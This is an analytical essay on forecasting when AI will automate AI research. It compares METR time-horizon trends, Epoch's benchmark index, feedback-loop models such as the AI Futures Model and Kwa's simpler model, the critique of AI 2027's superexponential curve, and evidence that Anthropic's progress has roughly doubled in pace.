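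METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Mythos 5 had shown the same weakness in METR's June test, where it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on in an open-ended research task. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation.

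Figures from inside AI companies suggest that AI can handle much longer tasks on benchmarks than in real research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lags the benchmarks by about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If so, the lag is growing, and the dates in the table are too early for ordinary research work by an unknown amount.

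The comparison is rough, because Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but it fits METR's results fairly well. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. It has also found that AI's performance falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check, since a program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to use.

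### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI tries to reduce the dependence on a single set of tasks by combining existing benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Suppose *α* is 1, and on an easy test model A scores 50 percent and model B scores 88 percent. B is then two units above A in capability. If B scores 12 percent on a hard test where model C scores 50 percent, C is two units above B. So C is four units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

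Epoch AI fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation used no release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same method to current models and rescales the numbers.

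Using one number per model hides some of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The newest benchmarks are also hard to place on the scale because almost every model scores near zero on them, and such scores give little idea of how far away success is.

In late 2025, Epoch AI extended the line by three years, to 4.4 units in October 2028. To make this easier to interpret, it converted capability into a METR time horizon:

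horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The resulting forecast was a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours and 4.5 units to 17 such weeks. In working time, 1,900 hours is almost a year, so the forecast is very close to the October 2028 date in the table for a one-year horizon. This agreement adds little support for the date, because Epoch AI fitted the conversion to METR's own data.

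The forecast has done well so far. The same line and formula imply a horizon of about 40 hours for November 2026, and METR measured 27 hours. That gap is about two months of progress at the current pace, and the new tasks alone could account for it.

It is harder to tell whether the combined index is rising faster than it did in 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's internal version rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark in which models have no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect most changes in pace.

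### Have abilities started to level off?

METR's data might also fit an S-curve that soon levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) tested this with METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The best-fitting single S-curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, so on that curve the steepest growth was already over.

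Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why progress had looked exponential. In their account, the basic abilities of language models grew as companies added data and computation, and then began to level off. From September 2024, companies trained models to reason step by step before answering, which started a new wave of growth. Their formula multiplies the two contributions:

*h* = *γ*₁*B*(1 + *γ*₂*R*)

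*B* is basic ability and *R* is reasoning ability, which is zero for models that don't reason. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. A product of several S-curves with staggered midpoints can look much like an exponential until the last one starts to flatten. On this view, horizons can keep doubling only if researchers keep finding new methods as productive as reasoning was.

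The table converts their average squared errors into typical misses in minutes.

| Curve | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both flexible curves | 23 minutes |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both exponential | 54 minutes |

These results are weaker evidence for the S-curves than they seem. Ge and colleagues measured errors on the same models they used to fit the curves, and they acknowledge that the curves differed in fitting method and number of adjustable parameters. The scoring also depends almost entirely on the strongest models. A 20-minute miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds 400 to the total squared error. Predicting 11 minutes for GPT-4, about twice its horizon in METR's original data, adds only about 30. METR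 fits the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the GPT-4 error much larger than the other. Forecasters have some reason to care most about the newest models, but a scoring method that gives almost no weight to the first five years can't show much about the shape of the whole curve.

Later models provide a better test of the single S-curve. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 came out on either side of its June 2025 midpoint, with horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve must have been at about 100 minutes then. Its ceiling was twice that, or a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and by November 2026 the best public models were at 27 hours, eight times the ceiling. Changes to METR's tasks are very unlikely to explain a gap that large, since the January revision raised no model's horizon by more than 55 percent.

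The two-part version has not failed so clearly. If reasoning was at its midpoint in June 2026, it could at most double afterwards, and basic ability should have had little growth left, so horizons could grow to not much more than twice their June length. METR's trend implies that they had grown almost threefold by 20 November. But that trend is an average over a longer period, and METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours in the months when the curve should have bent. The next few measurements should settle the matter, because if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, by the end of April 2027 they will be eight times as long as in June 2026, far longer than the two-part curve allows.

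Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their point still holds even though their single S-curve failed. A continuing exponential is the better guess for the next year, but METR's trend doesn't show whether another method will be ready to sustain progress when reasoning stops improving.

### A test closer to paid work

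A longer time horizon doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the AI's work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Remote Labor Index* by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counting how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

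This is strong evidence that progress in the past year went beyond automatically scored programming tasks, but it is less useful for setting a date. A straight line through the two best scores reaches 90 percent in early 2028, while an S-curve through the same scores, with a ceiling of 100 percent, reaches it in late summer 2027. Two points are too few to determine which curve is better, and the last few projects may be much harder than the rest.

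The economic value of such agents can also change much faster than their scores. Suppose a firm pays $1,000 for each project and spends $100 checking whether the AI's version is good enough, while the AI costs almost nothing. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the AI first on 100 projects saves $2,500 in fees but costs $10,000 in checking, so the firm loses money. At 41.3 percent, the firm saves $31,300 after checking, nearly a third of its old bill. If checking requires another expert and costs $500 a project, the firm still loses money at 41.3 percent and breaks even only at 50 percent.

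## How do models of AI-automated research turn a trend into a date?

Anyone who extends the trend in time horizons assumes that AI research will keep its recent pace. That may soon be wrong, because AI companies use their own models to do research. Better models speed up the research, which then produces even better models sooner. Several forecasters have written equations for this feedback loop and used them to calculate a date. In most of their forecasts, the date depends less on the loop than on guesses about how much of the research AI can already do and how much better it must get to do the rest.

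### The research equation

Most of these models use some version of one equation. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, *L* the amount of research labour and *C* the computing power for experiments:

d*S*/d*t* = *L*^*α* *C*^*ζ* *S*^(1−*β*)

This is the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms, with labour added. The exponent *α* sets how much extra labour helps. If it is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by only 23 percent, because people duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. The exponent *ζ* does the same for experiments, and *β* is again how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of *S* is *L*^*α* *C*^*ζ* / *S*^*β*. If *β* is 0.5, software that has become four times as efficient improves at half its earlier percentage rate unless labour or experiments increase.

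Once AI does all the research, *L* rises in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the company adds no chips, the growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*α*−*β*). When *α* is larger than *β*, each improvement speeds up the next without any more computing power, which forecasters call a software-only intelligence explosion. When *α* is smaller than *β*, each doubling of *S* takes longer than the last.

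This kind of explosion follows the same blow-up curve as before, with *e* = *α* − *β*. It reaches infinity after 1/(*ek*) years, where *k* is the growth rate when AI takes over. The table shows how long this takes if software is improving threefold a year at that point, and if automation immediately makes progress eight times as fast.

| *α* | *β* | *α*/*β* | Wait at the ordinary pace | Wait at eight times the pace |
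|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 18 years | 27 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 9 years | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 years | 5 months |

All three rows meet the condition for an explosion, but the waits range from five months to 18 years. Each wait starts only once AI does all the research, and that date can't be worked out from the condition.

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the ratio *α*/*β*, usually written *r*, for the research organisation Forethought in 2025. They based the estimate mainly on how quickly developers had learned to get the same performance from less computation, then raised it somewhat because better software also brings new abilities. Their central estimate was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave roughly a 60 percent chance that automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year. The central estimate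 is just above the critical value of 1, so if the true ratio is modestly lower, progress could slow down instead of accelerating.

### Can AI researchers do without more experiments?

Companies have been adding both labour and chips, so past data can't easily show what would happen if only labour grew. Suppose software efficiency doubled 1.2 times whenever labour and experiments both doubled. If labour accounted for half of that gain, doubling labour alone would have produced 0.6 doublings, too few for a software-only explosion.

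A shortage of experiments could also put a hard ceiling on research speed. Some models replace the product *L*^*α* *C*^*ζ* with a formula in which labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. With equal weights, and both inputs starting at 1, it is

research = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

When *ρ* is negative, research can never exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*) times its starting level, however many AI researchers a company adds. The ceiling is twofold for a *ρ* of −1, fourfold for −0.5 and about a hundredfold for −0.15. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that −0.15 is the median in the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's model of automated research. A twofold ceiling would stop an explosion almost at once, while a hundredfold one would leave room for decades of progress in a few years.

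In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario, expects its events to come much later, if they happen that way at all, because it expects experiments to be a serious constraint. Real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, and researchers need the results before they know what to try next.

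Forecasters who accept that experiments matter still disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times, and the AI Futures Model's at about eight. Anthropic's estimate comes to roughly 40. If the pace rises as a fixed power of labour, staff working eight times as fast would make progress 2.4 times as fast on the first estimate, twice as fast on the second and 1.5 times as fast on the third.

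### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson's 2023 model uses the loop to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if the necessary engineering and changes to working practices would be profitable and take less than a year. There must also be enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

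Davidson thought this gap requires a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which would take ten years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth in his original settings. His central result was about three years, which requires average growth of more than 20-fold a year. Growth speeds up because investors pay for much larger training runs as AI proves valuable, and because AI takes over more of the research on both software and chips. The tasks that AI can't yet do slow this process, because people still have to do them at human speed.

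To get a date, a forecaster must also estimate when AI will reach the start of the gap, which depends on how much computation full automation requires. Davidson's default settings put full automation around 2040. When Kokotajlo set the requirement to 3 × 10^29 operations, the same model projected that AI would automate 32 percent of AI research tasks in 2026 and that growth would explode in mid-2028.

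If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a smaller gap would make the transition faster but full automation would come later. With a 100-fold gap instead of a 10,000-fold one, AI that can do a fifth of tasks would arrive closer to full automation, so it would have less time to speed up the research.

### The AI Futures Model

Davidson had to guess the computing requirement for full automation, and his successors tried to derive it from test results instead. The first version of the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, starts with METR's time horizons. Its forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need at an 80 percent success rate. They convert METR's trend over time into a trend against effective compute and extend it until it reaches that horizon. The effective compute at that point is the requirement, and the rest of the model calculates when a leading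 company will meet it.

The required horizon is largely a matter of judgment. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, his median estimate at the time, that change brings the Automated Coder forward by about six months. The shape of the trend can matter far more. According to METR, changing the assumed amount by which each doubling is easier than the last could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

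As effective compute grows, AI takes over coding tasks along an S-curve. The curve's ceiling is set at 105 percent of tasks because a curve that levelled off at 100 percent would never quite reach full automation. Faster coding lets researchers set up experiments sooner, but they still need chips to run them, so each further gain in coding speed adds less to the pace of progress.

The model therefore tracks a second skill, which the forecasters call research taste: the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Better taste produces more progress from the same chips. The AI Futures Project reported in August that Lifland now assumes the best human researcher gets four times as much value from an experiment as a typical researcher does. Once the Automated Coder exists, better research taste drives much of the remaining progress towards the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI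 that a leading company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

Research judgment has its own version of the explosion condition. Even without new chips or better coding, progress accelerates if AI's judgment improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's original settings, 38 percent of simulations met this condition. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20 percent longer than the one before, so if the first doubling took three months, ten would take six and a half years. In AI 2027's original model, each doubling takes 30 percent less time than the last, so with the same start, ten would take less than ten months.

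But failing the condition did not make progress slow. Half of all simulations still went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within about five years, because companies kept adding chips. The August 2026 version simulates training runs, which makes the fastest outcomes less likely because a better algorithm doesn't affect the research until the company has used it to train a model.

### Coding speed instead of task length

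Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. This is the main reason the forecasters' August update relies most on coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it.

They explain the idea with a simpler model that has only three inputs. An AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so the model extrapolates the uplift minus 1. If *U*₀ is the uplift today, *U*₁ is the uplift at the Automated Coder and the excess over 1 doubles every *T* months, then

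wait in months = *T* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues date the Automated Coder to May 2028. In the table, one input changes at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder |
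|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The figure of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate their own speed. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that probably understated the uplift, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Uncertainty about the current uplift therefore shifts the forecast date by more than two and a half years, while raising the final threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The threshold's small effect is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where forecasters disagree about the threshold by much larger factors.

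The full model uses uplift less directly. It describes how AI takes over coding with three numbers: the uplift today, the spread in difficulty of coding tasks, and the capability at which AI can do them all. The forecasters used to set that capability from time horizons. Now they enter how fast uplift is rising and calculate the capability consistent with it.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that no uplift, however large, shows that AI can work without people. If AI does 95 percent of the coding instantly and engineers do the other 5 percent, the uplift is 20-fold, but the company still can't finish anything without its engineers. The full model avoids this problem only by assuming that AI's share of the tasks will eventually reach 100 percent. That assumption is plausible, but we can't confirm it from a trend in uplift.

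Research also includes work other than coding. METR (2026) combines the two in the formula

*Y* = *q*ₙ^*b* *q*ₒ^(1−*b*)

Here *Y* is research output, *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is the amount of other work and *b* is the share of time researchers spend on coding. If AI speeds up only the coding, output is multiplied by the coding uplift raised to the power *b*. A 20-fold coding uplift would raise output 4.5-fold for researchers who spend half their time on code and 2.5-fold for those who spend 30 percent.

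The model was soon out of date. By November, new evidence about the pace of research had led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses. Thomas Kwa of METR built a model with eight, in about 15 hours, to see how much of the result depended on the details. Kwa left out time horizons, research judgment and the possibility that AI ever does all the work. People do only the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI handles a fraction *f* of them, human labour on the rest is 1/(1 − *f*) times as concentrated:

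d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* *C*^*ζ* *S*^(1−*β*)

The fraction *f* follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute *E*:

*f* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*v*(ln *E* − ln *E*½)))

*E*½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Kwa guessed that *f* was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026 and that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50 to 73 percent automation would then take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

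A plain extrapolation shows how much depends on *v*. It starts in January 2026 with *f* at 37.5 percent and assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's figures for annual growth in software efficiency (fivefold) and computing power (2.6-fold).

| 1/*v* | Effective compute needed for 99 percent automation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100 times January 2026 | end of 2028 |
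| 2.85 | 2 million times | autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2 billion times | spring 2034 |

The full model's median is mid- to late 2032, about a year later than the table's middle row, even though the model includes the feedback loop and the table does not. Slower growth in chips after 2029 and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas more than cancel the loop's effect. Going from 37.5 to 99 percent automation makes human labour about 60 times as concentrated, but with an *α* of 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, that speeds up research only 2.3-fold.

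Kwa's ranges would make a software-only explosion very unlikely even if AI did all the research. Their midpoints give an *α*/*β* of about a third, compared with Forethought's 1.2. Yet in most simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, mainly because computing power grows fast. Forecasters can therefore disagree completely about whether software progress alone can cause an explosion and still agree that AI will do almost all AI research by the early 2030s.

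Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. Setting *β* to 0.9, which makes ideas much harder to find, delays 99 percent automation only to 2034. Kwa's conclusion is too strong to draw from the model, because every simulation assumes that automation follows the same smooth S-curve all the way to 99 percent. Kwa notes that there is little hope of checking this assumption against earlier data, since AI automated hardly any research before 2025. His overall view is less certain than the model's output. The similarity between his dates and those of the AI Futures Model adds little independent support, because he based his model on that one and took many inputs from existing models and from asking other researchers.

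### The argument over AI 2027's curve

The model behind AI 2027 shows the hazards of such models most clearly. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, and its simplest version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model after going through its code.

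Titotal's main target was a curve that grew faster than exponentially, to which the forecasters gave a weight of about 40 to 45 percent. The 80 percent horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, and every later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *T* the first doubling time and *a* the reduction, the horizon after *t* months is

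*H* = *H*₀ (1 − *at*/*T*)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *a*))

This becomes infinite when *t* equals *T*/*a*, which is 45 months here. For any later date the formula gives meaningless complex numbers.

The starting horizon does not appear in *T*/*a*. On this curve, an AI with a 15-minute horizon reaches a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 28 months. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, reaches it in 45 months. If the doubling time stayed at its initial value, the first would take three and a half years and the second 17 years. When a Reddit user tried the nanosecond figure in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on *T* and *a*, and barely on how capable AI is today. The forecasters had set *a* at 10 percent, with no range of uncertainty.

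METR's data could not have determined the value. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to the same points, and the fits looked almost the same. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Across six defensible curves, forecasts for the arrival of superhuman coding ranged from within a year to never.

Even the "exponential" version was faster than exponential in calendar time, because the model added a separate speed-up from AI doing research. When titotal ran that part backwards, it implied that AI had slowed research in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped it up by 3 to 30 percent. In a second, more complex version of the model, the forecasters entered their own dates into the simulation. It did not use the dates from a curve fitted to a benchmark of AI research tasks,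 although the model seemed to be based on that curve.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. The strange result for 2022 came from a programming error. The code was supposed to interpolate the speed-up minus 1 between today's AI and a superhuman coder, but it interpolated the whole speed-up. Halfway between a speed-up of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the correct method gives 1.87 and the faulty one gave 3.06, so the simulation gave early AI far too large a speed-up. Fixing the error moved the median date nine months later. Together with the other corrections, including some from a second critic, the fix moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent.

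The forecasters defended the curve itself and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build one, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters also expect long tasks to have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new specialist knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which the AI would already have learned. They answered the objection about nanoseconds by saying that an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time.

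That is a fair answer about the nanoseconds, and the argument from infinite horizons is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. But the date depends on when the bend starts and how sharp it is, and the argument doesn't show either. Lifland's own guesses about the sharpness lead to very different dates. Each doubling seemed about 7 percent easier than the last when he compared hour-long projects with week-long ones, and about 30 percent easier when he compared week-long projects with year-long ones. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at the first rate and after 15 months at the second.

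Titotal also argued that people should not base important decisions on models with so little theory or data behind them. The AI Futures Project replied that everyone who chooses a career or a policy makes some assumption about when AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable as long as the reader knows how much of the result is intuition, and the project has since added a warning about this.

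The model that replaced it, the AI Futures Model, forecasts the superhuman coder about five years later with Lifland's median settings, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. Roughly two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. The new one includes diminishing returns, so the extra speed fades as ideas get harder to find. Counting experiments as an input, assuming slower growth in staff and chips, and updating other parameters, mainly those for the time horizon trend, each added about a year. Most of the delay therefore came from changes to the equations and assumptions, not from new measurements of AI.

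## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and what dates follow?

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave forecasters a new measurement to put into these models. Anthropic had let the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

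### Is progress really twice as fast?

The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

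These differences greatly affect the dates. The table shows the effect on a milestone that was four years away at the old pace, assuming the new pace lasts.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Wait for the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the other analyses | 1.1 | 44 months |
| All developers | 1.4 | 34 months |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 25 months |
| Highest of the other analyses | 2.9 | 17 months |

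METR suggests two possible reasons for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, so some of the apparent speed-up would be the scores catching up with the models' ability. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make its own record the better guide. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

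According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR added the latest unreleased models. Those models also rule out an explanation that the public models alone had left open, that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the old rate. But on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A one-time jump shouldn't be extrapolated, so on this reading forecasts should use 1.63.

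Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, thinks the speed-up may be a delayed gain from reasoning models. In November, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, pointed to a similar break in OpenAI's scores. They began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's continued at their old rate until late 2025. If AI had sped up research across the industry on top of the gain from reasoning, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, but each company has doubled its pace only once. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's doubling, because the assistants of 2024 weren't good enough.

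This objection is serious and fits the lower figure for all developers. METR also lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason its estimate could be too high. But the objection is more about the cause of the faster progress than its pace. If Anthropic has simply moved to a steeper trend, milestones will still arrive sooner than the old trend implied, but there is less reason to expect the trend to keep getting steeper.

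### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that publishing it could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, but it depends on companies for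 access and says that criticising redactions could reduce that access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Anthropic's own figures were already close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, though Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These estimates support one another less than they seem to, because they all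 come from inside one company.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because each chip now tests better ideas. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to calculate that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself speed up overall progress 1.24-fold. A follow-up post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), allows for such an increase and attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

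Tadepalli has no figures for how Anthropic's experiment compute grew. METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its chips, and Anthropic cancelled a planned check on the split between capabilities and safety work. You could also credit AI with the extra experiments if they were worth running only because AI had made researchers faster. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a company can raise the share of its chips that goes to experiments only until it has no more chips to reassign.

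### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra estimates that the labour uplift at Anthropic may need to be about tenfold. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Greenblatt at Redwood Research interprets a fourfold uplift as AI helping as much as if all technical staff worked at four times their normal speed, including in meetings, without AI. Having ten times as many staff would help less than a tenfold uplift.

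Cotra starts from effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms used to contribute two units of growth a year and training compute one, doubling the total means going from three units to six. Training compute still contributes one, so algorithms have to contribute five, 2.5 times as much as before. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

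Cotra assumes that researchers and experiments are about equally important for finding better algorithms, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

That is enough to start the faster pace but not to keep it going, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose algorithms were improving threefold a year, and now improve at 2.5 times that rate. The labour uplift needed at the start is 2.5², or 6.25. With Forethought's central value of 1.2 for *α*/*β*, the uplift would have to grow about fourfold a year to hold the new pace, and would reach ten after four months. Cotra doesn't give this calculation, but the result is close to her rough figure.

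The estimate is sensitive to every step. If *m* is the overall speed-up due to AI, *s* is the share of earlier growth that came from algorithms and *w* is the weight of labour relative to experiments, then the uplift needed at the start is

uplift = (1 + (*m* − 1)/*s*)^(1/*w*)

The first row of the table uses *m* = 2, *s* = 2/3 and *w* = 0.5, and each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift at the start |
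|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| AI raises the pace 1.7-fold | 2.05 | 4.2 |
| AI raises the pace 1.3-fold | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| Algorithms gave 40 percent of earlier growth | 3.5 | 12 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Experiment compute is twice its trend | 2.5 | 3.1 |

An *m* of 1.7 is roughly METR's main estimate if AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra pace. The same calculation for all developers gives 1.3. The 40 percent share corresponds to threefold growth in algorithms and fivefold growth in training compute. Combining an *m* of 1.7 with Tadepalli's extra experiments lowers the starting uplift to about two, so the public evidence is compatible with anything from a modest uplift to an enormous one.

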